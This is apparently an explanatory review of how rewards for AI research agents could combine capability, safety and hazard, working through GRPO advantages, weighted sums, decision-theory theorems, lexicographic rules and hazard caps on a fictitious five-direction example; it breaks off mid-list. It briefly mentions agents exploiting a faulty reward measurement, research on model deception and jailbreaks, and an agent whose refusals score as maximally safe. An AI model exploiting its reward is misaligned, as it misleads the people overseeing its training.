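# Combining capability, safety and hazard when rewarding an AI's choice of research directions

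## How an AI is rewarded for its choice of research directions

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, selects or carries out research. A research direction is a question or line of work to pursue, such as finding a cheaper way to train language models or building a tool that shows when a model is lying. Developers can train an agent to choose between directions much as they train it to write code. They give each choice a number, called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring choices become more likely. The hard part is deciding what goes into the reward. A direction may make AI systems more capable or safer, and the work itself may be dangerous, so the reward has to set how much each of these counts relative to the others.

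For now, people choose most research directions. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its staff still set the research priorities, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents write. The company wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In smaller experiments, agents already choose the direction themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran 30 searches in which agents picked their own direction for fixing a flaw in a model, and 30 in which an experienced human researcher's idea set the direction. The two sets did about equally well.

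Language models already have fairly stable leanings about research directions before they are rewarded for choosing them. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps for real machine-learning projects. One step in each pair came from the project's authors and the other from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' step both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. The authors' choice is not a right answer (in a small pilot, people sided with it 61% of the time). Trehan and Chopra point out that no verifiable objective exists yet at this stage of research.

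### The three terms

The *capability term* scores how much a direction would improve AI performance. The most direct way to measure that is to try the idea. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model proposes changes to a training program, a computer runs each one, and the reward is the resulting model's accuracy, or zero if the code fails. This takes a lot of computing, so other groups predict the result instead. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to pick which of two ideas would do better on a given benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains the proposing model itself on predicted gains.

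The *safety term* scores how much a direction would reduce risk from AI. Some well-understood failures, such as caving in to a user's false belief, have public benchmarks, and a method's effect on a benchmark can serve as the score. Chen and colleagues use the share of the remaining gap that a method closes. A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, for example, closes half the gap. Much safety research has no such benchmark, but developers can instead use the judgement of safety researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate in *TASTE* (2026) that safety researchers agree with one another on roughly 77% of a filtered set of proposal pairs. Feedback on capability is easier to get. In the paper version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly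 than capability once AI does the research on both.

The *hazard term* penalises harm that the direction itself could cause, for example by giving a dangerous method to people who would misuse it. Usually a language model scores this harm using a scoring guide. *SciTrace* (2026) has GPT-4o grade a scientific agent's output from 1 (weapons or catastrophic harm) to 5 (no possible misuse), based on how severe the harm would be and how well the safeguards would hold. A structural model of a resistance protein from a high-priority pathogen scored 3. *SciHazard* (2026) breaks harm into components before scoring it, and its scores agree with experts' much more closely than those of earlier automatic measures. Both methods grade text that an AI has already produced, whereas a hazard term for research directions has to grade a plan before anyone knows what the work will find.

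Safety and hazard are separate quantities, but they are easy to confuse, partly because papers on scientific agents tend to write "safety" when they mean low hazard. Red-teaming a model (attacking it on purpose to find its weak points) may greatly improve safety, but it may also produce a list of attacks that work.

Suppose an agent can choose from five research directions, each scored from 0 to 10 on each term. The scores are fictitious, and a higher hazard score is worse.

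| Direction | Capability | Safety | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe (a better way to train large models) | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Interpretability tool (for inspecting a model's internal workings) | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Oversight method (for checking the work of a stronger model) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Red-teaming (searching for attacks that make a model misbehave) | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Benchmark refresh (replacing worn-out test questions) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

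### How a score changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. This method suits the choice of research directions because it doesn't require anyone to supply the right answer, which nobody knows.

The algorithm behind most work on research ideas is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Given one prompt, say a research goal, the model samples a group of proposals, and the reward function scores each of them. The algorithm then works out how far each proposal stands above or below its group:

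advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. Training makes proposals with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Most versions also limit how far a single update can move the model, and many add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

If the five directions form one group and the reward is the capability term alone, the mean reward is 4.2. The training recipe scores 4.8 points above the mean and the oversight method 0.8 above, so training makes the agent more likely to propose either one. Red-teaming scores 0.2 below the mean, the interpretability tool 2.2 below and the benchmark refresh 3.2 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.8, gives the training recipe an advantage of roughly +1.7 and the benchmark refresh roughly −1.1. After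 thousands of such groups, the agent will mostly propose training recipes.

Scoring the same group on safety alone flips four of the five signs. The interpretability tool and red-teaming move above the average, the training recipe and the oversight method drop below it, and only the benchmark refresh is below average both times. Under a reward based on hazard alone, the benchmark refresh ties with the interpretability tool for first place, because a project that does almost nothing is also almost harmless. Real evaluations can also favor inaction. In *SafeScientist* (2025), which tests a research agent built to refuse dangerous requests, a task that the agent rejects as unsafe gets the top safety score of 5 and is left out of the quality average.

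GRPO compares each proposal's score with the mean of its group. If the agent had proposed a second training recipe with a capability of 8 instead of the benchmark refresh, the mean would have been 5.6, and the oversight method, still scoring 5, would have become less likely instead of more likely. A penalty applied equally to every proposal in a group has no effect, because it lowers the mean by as much as it lowers each score. So a hazard term can affect what the agent learns only when the proposals in a group differ in hazard.

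### A reward made from citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, March 2026) gives one of the most fully worked examples of a reward with a single term. The researchers trained one model to judge research ideas, then used its judgments to reward a second model for the ideas it proposed.

Tong and colleagues trained the judge on citations. They used 2.1 million preprints to build 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. The judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and predicted which paper had more citations. It was trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the test, the judge saw every pair twice with the order reversed and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The larger judge, with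 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. A smaller one with 4 billion parameters improved from 58.1% to 77.3%. Both remained accurate on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in the training pairs.

The idea generator gets a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. Scoring one idea in isolation is difficult, so Tong and colleagues run a tournament. The generator produces a group of ideas, the judge compares each with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of five, an idea that beats three of the other four earns 0.75. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, however good the ideas are. The generator can therefore learn which of its ideas the judge prefers, but not whether any of them is good enough to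 pursue.

Training improved the generator's ideas by the available measure, a majority vote of three large language models. The panel preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's idea to its untrained version's for 81.5% of the test papers. The generator was trained with the small judge, which had 77.3% accuracy. With an untrained model as the judge, the generator still reached 73.0%, so the citation data added 8.5 points, and a good part of the improvement came from optimising against any reasonable judge. Nobody carried out the ideas, which Tong and colleagues list among the study's limitations. The ideas also have no citation counts, because nobody has written them up, so the judge's accuracy can't be checked on the comparisons that set the reward.

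Citations have their critics. Trehan and Chopra object that they reflect the visibility of authors and labs, the prestige of venues and network effects more than the quality of the research, and that they arrive years late. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, accept citations as a signal but fault Tong and colleagues for comparing papers that pursue different goals, which lets a fashionable topic pass for a good idea. Their own reward model reads a research goal together with an idea and predicts one of five citation levels, from very low to very high. The reward is that level rescaled to run from 0 to 5:

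reward = 5 × predicted level / 4, with levels numbered 0 to 4

It matches the exact level 48.0% of the time and is within one level 90.6% of the time. Kale and colleagues trained their generator with groups of only four ideas, and the share of its ideas that AI judges rated as impactful rose from 30.66% to 51.66%. With so few levels and such small groups, all four ideas can easily get the same level, in which case the generator learns nothing from the group.

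Neither reward accounts for safety or hazard. A citation count can be equally high for an attack on language models and for a defence against it. Citations are also only a loose measure of capability, because they track influence on other researchers, and a paper can be very influential without making any AI system better.

### What published systems reward

Some systems combine several scores in the reward but still cover only one of the three terms. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) averages three scores with equal weight, all about the quality of the proposal: distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance to the problem. *TIGER* (2026) trains an idea generator on the taste of one researcher at a time, and its reward model depends heavily on whose ratings it is fitted to. A model fitted to one doctoral researcher's ratings agreed with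 that researcher on 80% of pairs, while one fitted to ratings by Haiku, an AI model, agreed with the same researcher on 46%.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to putting hazard into a training reward. The model writes a research plan for a goal that people have set, and a frozen copy of the original model grades the plan against ten requirements drawn from a published paper. A requirement counts as met only if the matching part of the plan violates none of seven guidelines. One of these is "no ethical issues", defined to include any potential for negative consequences. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan breaks the length or format rules. This penalizes hazard only mildly. A dangerous step in the part of the plan that answers a single requirement lowers the reward by 0.1, the same as vagueness or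 needless expense there, while an overlong plan lowers it by 1. In the final tests, the trained models did no better on the ethics guideline than the untrained one.

Chen and colleagues combine safety with capability but leave out hazard. Their agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that reduce one failure at a time, such as deception or vulnerability to jailbreaks. The score is the geometric mean of the gaps closed on three to five safety benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. A method is disqualified if the trained model does significantly worse than the original on any of three general capability tests, but capability gains do not raise the score. The agents see the score and try to raise it as they search, but it is not a training reward because it does not update their own parameters.

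Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates and ranks scientific hypotheses, also comes close to rewarding an AI for its choice of research directions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) lists five default criteria for the hypotheses: plausibility, novelty, testability, fit with the scientist's goal, and safety, meaning that they don't enable harmful research. Hypotheses compete in a tournament with chess-style ratings, but the tournament only selects among outputs while the system runs and doesn't change the underlying model.

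As of early December 2026, published systems train agents on one or two of capability, safety and hazard, but none trains on all three. The argument over how to combine them is therefore about designs that nobody has tried at scale.

There are broadly four views on how to combine capability, safety and hazard in the reward. Some favor a weighted sum, because designers then have to state their trade-offs in numbers and can change them. Others would give a direction no credit for capability or safety until its hazard is below a set limit, because otherwise a large enough benefit can outweigh almost any danger. A third group would keep the terms separate for as long as possible and have people choose among the directions that no other direction beats on all three. A fourth group thinks the formula gets too much attention, since an agent trained hard on a faulty measurement will learn to exploit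 the fault however the terms are combined.

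## The case for a weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies each term by a fixed number, its weight, and adds the results. Hazard enters with a minus sign:

reward = a × capability + b × safety − c × hazard

The weights a, b and c are non-negative. If all three are 1, the five directions score as follows.

| Direction | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 9 + 1 − 6 | 4 |
| Interpretability tool | 2 + 8 − 1 | 9 |
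| Oversight method | 5 + 4 − 4 | 5 |
| Red-teaming | 4 + 7 − 5 | 6 |
| Benchmark refresh | 1 + 3 − 1 | 3 |

The interpretability tool has the highest score, 9. The group's average is 5.4, so GRPO would make the interpretability tool much more likely, red-teaming slightly more likely and the other three less likely.

Most researchers who combine several objectives use a weighted sum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a technical introduction to sequential decisions under uncertainty, calls linear rules "by far the most popular". In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training one model on preset preferences as the most conventional approach. They list as practical drawbacks that performance doesn't change in proportion to the weights and that new weights mean retraining from scratch.

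### Every choice implies an exchange rate

Supporters of the weighted sum point out that nobody can avoid trading the terms off. A developer who picks red-teaming over the interpretability tool gains 2 points of capability, gives up 1 point of safety and accepts 4 more points of hazard. That developer has given capability a weight relative to safety and hazard, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

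Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, made the same point about dams and power stations. Analysts built detailed models of what a project would do to the environment, then left officials to weigh the effects in their heads. Keeney wanted the officials to write their preferences as a formula, so that anyone could see how much of one good they would give up for another. A formula also helps show where groups disagree. For example, it might show that one group would sacrifice every fish in a stream for a 1,000-megawatt power plant, while another wouldn't give up 1% of them.

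Another argument supports using the same exchange rate for every project. Suppose an agent accepts a swap on one project that gains 1 point of capability and loses 3 points of safety. It then rejects a swap on another project that would gain 2 points of capability and lose 1 point of safety. If it reversed both decisions, it would end up with 1 more point of capability and 2 more points of safety. An agent whose exchange rate varies between projects can therefore end up with less capability and less safety than it could have had. Fixed weights prevent this, provided that gains from separate projects can be added together.

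### When separate scores can be added

When someone chooses between known outcomes with at least three attributes, a sum can represent their preferences if and only if the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*, meaning that how the person trades off any group of attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others. This standard result in decision analysis is in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, and *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) restates it.

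This restricts how a developer can value research directions. A developer who would give up 2 points of safety for 1 of capability when hazard is 1 must accept the same trade when hazard is 6. Many people would be less willing to give up safety as the work got more dangerous, and no sum can represent their preferences.

If the condition holds, the theorem gives a formula of this kind:

value = a × f(capability) + b × g(safety) + c × h(hazard)

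The functions f, g and h convert raw scores into value, and they can be curved, so the theorem supports adding converted scores. The weighted sum at the start of this section also assumes that every point on a scale matters equally, so going from hazard 5 to 6 lowers the total by as much as going from 1 to 2.

Smith and Dyer warn that finding the right curves is harder than it looks. Analysts usually score each attribute separately and then add the scores, as in a US Air Force study that rated 43 system concepts on 134 attributes. Smith and Dyer show how this can go wrong with a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a measure of consumption. Those preferences fit a sum only after taking logarithms. The person would naturally put the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1 at 0.6, but the correct sum puts it at about 0.45.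 A sum of the natural answers even assigns value to perfect health that lasts no time. A reward for research directions runs the same risk if capability, safety and hazard are each scored by a different grader.

### When one number is enough

Nobody knows in advance how a research project will turn out, so a reward also has to rank gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked when a single reward number can express everything a designer wants. Their answer starts with four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

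- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both gambles doesn't change which one the designer prefers.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

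Preferences that meet these conditions behave as if the designer gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and maximized the average. These four conditions are enough for a one-off choice of research direction, but an agent that chooses repeatedly needs a fifth, which Bowling and colleagues add. Putting the same step before two possible futures must either leave the difference in their values unchanged or shrink it by a factor that depends only on that step. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the designer's preferences if and only if all five conditions hold.

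Bowling and colleagues apply this to an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Separate numbers for each objective can express more preferences than a single number can, but the additional preferences all violate at least one condition. Independence and continuity are the conditions most likely to fail in research, because a hard limit on expected hazard can violate both.

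The theorem guarantees that a suitable number exists but doesn't show how to calculate it from capability, safety and hazard. Multiplying the three terms would also produce a single number, so the case for adding them needs a further argument, which comes from welfare economics.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) proves that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, under three assumptions. Each person's preferences satisfy the conditions of expected utility, society's preferences satisfy them too, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the theorem to an AI agent, with the agent's objectives in place of the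 people. The same weights then have to apply in every situation the agent meets.

The key step of the proof is short. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people and some fruit, and it works just as well with capability and safety. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads brings a capability gain and a safety gain together. Tails brings neither.
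- Heads brings the capability gain alone. Tails brings the safety gain alone.

Each gain has a 50% chance either way. Judged on capability alone the two tosses are equally good, and the same goes for safety, so the third assumption makes them equally good overall. Expected utility then requires that

½ U(both) + ½ U(neither) = ½ U(capability only) + ½ U(safety only)

Setting the utility of "neither" to zero gives U(both) = U(capability only) + U(safety only). Each term's weight is how much that gain is worth on the overall scale.

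Someone who thinks a capability gain is dangerous without a matching safety gain will prefer the first toss to the second, because the first never produces a capability gain alone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that philosophers have attacked the assumption for gambles while accepting it for outcomes that are certain. Keeney gives conditions on preferences that leave two possible formulas, one additive and one multiplicative. Indifference between the two tosses rules out the multiplicative one, so the case for adding depends on whether designers are indifferent.

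The theorem also leaves the signs of the weights open. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives conditions that fix them. The weights can't be negative if a prospect that is at least as good on every term is always at least as good overall. They must all be positive if, in addition, a prospect that is better on one term and no worse on the others is always better overall. A developer who thought AI was already advancing too fast would deny that more capability makes a prospect better when the other terms are equal, and could consistently give capability a negative weight.

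The theorem's utilities also differ from ordinary scores. If the safety scale measures utility, an even chance of 8 or 0 must be exactly as good as a guaranteed 4, but a grader's scale from 0 to 10 may not have this property.

Another difficulty arises when objectives are discounted at different rates. Pitis imagines an agent that discounts future play steeply and future work only slightly. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three outcomes. An agent that discounted capability gains faster than safety gains could put off safety research in the same way. Pitis proves that a reward can't avoid this for every set of objectives unless the objectives share a discount rate or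 the reward depends on the agent's history.

A different objection is that a careful developer may have no exchange rate. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop the requirement that people and society can rank every pair of prospects, known as completeness. The theorem then yields a set of weighted sums instead of one. The claim that any consistent chooser trades at a single rate therefore depends on completeness, which demands decisiveness as much as consistency. A supporter of weights can reply that an agent in training needs a number for every proposal, so somebody has to settle on a rate anyway.

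### An option that no weights select

Even if a developer accepts all these assumptions, a weighted sum may be unable to select some reasonable options. The oversight method is on the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. It has more capability than the interpretability tool or red-teaming, and more safety and less hazard than the training recipe, but no choice of non-negative weights makes it the winner.

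The reason is easiest to see on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, leaving out hazard for now. The training recipe is at (9, 1) and the interpretability tool is at (2, 8). Capability and safety add up to 10 at every point on the straight line between these two projects. Red-teaming is above the line at (4, 7), where the scores add up to 11. The oversight method is below it at (5, 4), where they add up to 9.

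Choosing weights is like choosing the angle of a ruler on the graph. If the ruler slides in from the top right without turning, the first point it touches has the highest weighted sum. At every angle, the ruler touches one of the other points before it reaches the oversight method. Including hazard makes the graph three-dimensional and turns the ruler into a flat sheet, but the oversight method still lies in a dent that the sheet can't reach.

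A little arithmetic proves it. Take a mix of 45% training recipe and 55% interpretability tool:

| Option | Capability | Safety | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 5.15 | 4.85 | 3.25 |
| Oversight method | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The mix is better on all three terms, so it gets a higher weighted reward than the oversight method unless every weight is zero. With weights of 1, it scores 6.75 to the oversight method's 5. But the mix's reward is an average of its two ingredients' rewards, and an average can't be higher than both, so at least one ingredient must also get a higher reward than the oversight method. The same argument works for any mix with between about 43% and 57% training recipe.

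Red-teaming is also a compromise, but it ranks first under some weights. It has the highest weighted sum, 11, when capability and safety each have a weight of 1 and hazard has a weight of 0.

In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) explain geometrically why changing the weights reaches every part of a Pareto front only if the front has no dents. They add that even without dents, evenly spaced weights often produce options that bunch together, so trying a few sets of weights can give a poor picture of what is available.

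How much this matters for language models is less clear. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve math problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One of their methods keeps the chosen weights but scales up the whole reward when training finds a new point on the Pareto front. In one GRPO comparison with accuracy weighted most heavily, this method raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened responses. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. Lu and colleagues cite dents in the front as a reason to abandon fixed weights, but they also found that some objectives are quicker to learn than others. Their gains could therefore come from better use of training time rather than from finding options that fixed weights miss.

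### Whether a portfolio solves the problem

A defender of the weighted sum can accept that it never selects the oversight method and argue that this is no loss. Suppose the agent has 100 equal grants to give out. It could fund 100 projects like the oversight method, or 45 like the training recipe and 55 like the interpretability tool. The second portfolio has more capability, more safety and less hazard on average, so the agent was right to pass over the oversight method.

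The theory of sequential decisions supports this reply. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that choosing between two policies at random gives the weighted average of their returns. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, conclude that an agent that may randomize needs only mixtures of policies that are each optimal for some set of weights. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives an example where linear preferences fit well, in which each objective is a resource that the agent can buy or sell on an open market. An agent with 100 grants is in a similar position, because it can always swap a capability project for a safety project.

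A weighted sum alone won't lead the agent to choose the mix, though. With weights of 1, the interpretability tool scores 9 and the mix 6.75, so all 100 grants go to interpretability. The agent would accept a split only if the weights make the two kinds of project tie, and then every split scores the same. A defender of the weighted sum would say that this is correct if the weights are correct. But developers who want a balanced portfolio would have to set the split themselves or lower the score of each additional project of the same kind.

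The reply fails if the agent can pursue only one direction. A lab with enough computing power for one large project can't run 45% of one and 55% of another and expect matching shares of the results. It could choose between them at random with those odds, but it would then have a 45% chance of ending up with the training recipe, which has a safety score of 1 and a hazard score of 6. By the independence condition, a developer who prefers the oversight method to either of those projects should also prefer it to a random choice between them.

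Such a preference is perfectly consistent. Suppose the penalty for hazard rises steeply:

reward = 4 × capability + safety − hazard³ / 10

The oversight method now wins with 17.6. The interpretability tool scores 15.9, the training recipe 15.4, red-teaming 10.5 and the benchmark refresh 6.9. This formula still adds the terms, and it fits Keeney and Raiffa's model, which allows curved scales. The oversight method loses under every ordinary weighted sum because those sums use linear scales. A supporter of adding can make the oversight method win by curving the hazard scale, but then has to justify the curve as well as the weights.

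Even an agent with many grants can go wrong if hazard doesn't average across projects. Keeney compares a policy that is certain to kill half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all or none. The average loss is the same, but most people would choose the certain loss. In research, a single disaster may outweigh everything else, so the relevant measure is the chance that at least one project causes a disaster.

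Whether the mix is then worse depends on what a hazard point means. Suppose each point adds a 0.1% chance that a project causes a disaster, independently of the other projects. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 33% with 100 oversight projects and 28% with the mix, so the defender's reply holds. Now suppose the scale works more like the one for earthquakes, so that a hazard of 6 means a 1% chance of disaster and each 2-point drop divides that chance by ten. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 10% with 100 oversight projects and 36% with the mix, even though the mix still has the lower average hazard score.

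The average hazard score also stays the same as the number of projects grows, while the total risk rises. If each hazard point adds a 0.1% chance of disaster, one oversight project with a score of 4 has a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster, and a hundred of them have a 33% chance. A reward that scores each proposal separately doesn't account for this accumulated risk, whatever weight it gives to hazard.

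## The case for putting hazard first

Any weighted sum lets gains in capability and safety offset hazard. With weights of 1, a direction with the maximum hazard of 10 would still earn 10 if it also scored 10 on capability and 10 on safety, beating the interpretability tool's 9. A higher weight on hazard raises the gains needed to offset it but doesn't rule out the trade. People who would put hazard first think some harms shouldn't be accepted for any benefit. If a project might hand someone a working biological weapon, they don't care how much it would speed up the next language model.

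*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends a general version of this view. "Non-Archimedean" means that value comes in levels, and no amount of value at a lower level makes up for a loss at a higher one. For example, a robot should refuse to fetch a coffee if it would have to kill someone to do so, however much its owner wants the coffee.

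Developers can turn the view into a training rule with a strict order, a cap, or a limit on average hazard that training enforces through a changing penalty. These rules lead to different choices among the five directions. A strict order leads the agent to choose the interpretability tool, a cap can lead it to choose the oversight method, and a limit on the average can leave it proposing the training recipe 60% of the time.

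### A strict order

A lexicographic rule ranks research directions by hazard first, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter. It uses safety only to break ties, and capability only to break the ties that remain. The interpretability tool and the benchmark refresh tie on hazard, so the rule picks the tool for its higher safety score, 8 to 3, without comparing capability.

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know these scores in advance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give two families of algorithms for this case. In the first, the agent keeps an estimate of how much of each reward every action will eventually bring. To choose an action, it goes through these steps:

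1. Start with all the available actions.
2. Find the best estimate for the first reward, and drop every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance.
3. Do the same to the surviving actions with the second reward, and so on down the list.
4. Pick at random from the actions that are left.

The agent occasionally tries a random action instead, but does so less often as it learns. After each action, it updates its estimates, assuming that its future choices will pass through the same filters.

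Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns the lexicographically best behavior under certain conditions, including that it keeps trying every action in every situation and that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. Designers usually can't check the tolerance condition beforehand. If the tolerance is too large, the long-run loss on the top reward is still at most the tolerance divided by (1 − discount factor), where the discount factor is how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent could lose up to 1 point.

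The second family changes a model's parameters directly, as language-model training does. It improves the first objective until progress stops, records the level reached, and then improves the second objective while keeping the first within the tolerance of that level. To save time, the algorithm works on all objectives at once, with slower updates for lower priorities.

The experiments went well on the whole, but two results matter for research agents. In a grid world with unsafe squares, the safest of the lexicographic algorithms never earned any reward. In a simulation of a busy road junction, all the algorithms tested crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. It is less reassuring when the first objective is to lower hazard, because an agent that couldn't find a way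 to do so would go on to pursue safety and capability with the hazard as high as ever. The algorithms also guarantee safety only at the end of learning.

### Strict orders for language models

This method needs some adaptation for language models. *SPA* (2025), which ranks harmlessness above helpfulness, concludes that fully optimizing harmlessness before starting on helpfulness is infeasible for these models. It trains on pairs of answers in which the preferred one does better by both measures. Jang and Campos (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, first train a specialist model for each objective. A student model then writes an answer, and a series of gates checks it against the objectives in order of priority. At the first objective on which the answer falls short, the algorithm takes a correction from that objective's specialist. It removes any part of the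 correction that works against a higher-priority specialist, and the student learns from the rest. On three math benchmarks, choosing specialists by priority beat choosing them at random.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, build the priority into GRPO itself. Their method, PAPO, calculates a separate advantage for the primary and the secondary objective. If the two have the same sign, it adds them. If they conflict, the secondary one can only shrink the primary one:

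combined = primary × (1 − tanh(|secondary| / |primary|))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the combined advantage always has the same sign as the primary advantage. The full formula also has a weight on the secondary advantage, which is set to 1 here. The table below applies the formula to the five directions, with low hazard as the primary objective and capability as the secondary.

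| Direction | Hazard advantage | Capability advantage | Sum | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | −1.26 | +1.72 | +0.46 | −0.15 |
| Interpretability tool | +1.17 | −0.79 | +0.38 | +0.48 |
| Oversight method | −0.29 | +0.29 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Red-teaming | −0.78 | −0.07 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Benchmark refresh | +1.17 | −1.15 | +0.02 | +0.29 |

Simply adding the advantages ranks the training recipe first, although it has the highest hazard of the five directions. PAPO ranks the interpretability tool first and makes the training recipe less likely. But PAPO only keeps directions with above-average hazard below those with below-average hazard, so the training recipe still ranks above red-teaming, which is less hazardous. The average is also taken within the group, so if an agent proposed only dangerous directions, PAPO would still reward the least dangerous of them.

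*EvoIdeator* (2026) applies a priority rule to scientific ideas, which brings it closest to the choice of research directions. A checklist marks each idea as passing or failing nine criteria, five of which are primary, including one called Risk. If an idea meets at least four of the primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets, which is meant to encourage progress early in training. As published, the formula can reverse the priority. An idea that meets all nine criteria earns 5, while one that fails Risk and one other primary criterion but meets the remaining seven earns 7.

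### A cap on hazard

A cap sets a limit on hazard, and differences below that limit don't affect the choice. A cap of 4 rules out the training recipe and red-teaming. If the agent then takes the remaining direction with the highest capability, it chooses the oversight method, which no weighted sum of the three scores can select. If it maximizes safety instead, it chooses the interpretability tool.

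The simplest way to build a hazard cap into the reward is to give a direction its capability score if its hazard is 4 or less, and zero otherwise. The oversight method then gets a reward of 5, the interpretability tool 2, the benchmark refresh 1, and the other two directions 0. The mean reward is 1.6, so GRPO makes the oversight method much more likely and the interpretability tool slightly more likely.

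This reward is zero for every direction above the hazard cap, so a direction with a hazard of 4.1 earns the same as one with a hazard of 10. If every proposal in a group exceeds the cap, the agent learns nothing from that group. Yuan and colleagues make the same complaint about gates in language-model training, such as those that give credit for a short answer only if it is correct.

Developers can also enforce a cap outside the reward. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) discusses masking, in which a filter blocks forbidden actions as the agent chooses, while the agent keeps learning. A filter works even if training hasn't yet taught the agent to avoid dangerous directions, but the agent may then never learn to avoid them by itself.

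The direction selected depends on where the hazard cap is set. With capability as the second criterion, any cap from 1 up to just under 4 selects the interpretability tool. A cap from 4 up to just under 6 selects the oversight method, and a cap of 6 selects the training recipe. A committee that chose 6 instead of 5 would therefore select the most hazardous direction on the list.

A cap also implies a trade-off between hazard and benefit. Below the limit, extra hazard doesn't count against a project, so with a cap of 4 the agent would prefer the oversight method to a harmless project with a capability of 4.9. Above the limit, no benefit is large enough to justify a project. Few people's views about danger change that abruptly at one point on a scale, though an abrupt rule is at least easy to state and check. Like a weight, a cap on each proposal doesn't limit the accumulated risk of many projects.

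### A limit enforced during training

A third approach keeps a penalty for hazard in the reward but lets training set its size. The designer chooses a limit on average hazard, say 4, and the reward becomes

reward = capability − λ × (hazard − 4)

The number λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent proposes a batch of directions, and graders score their capability and hazard.
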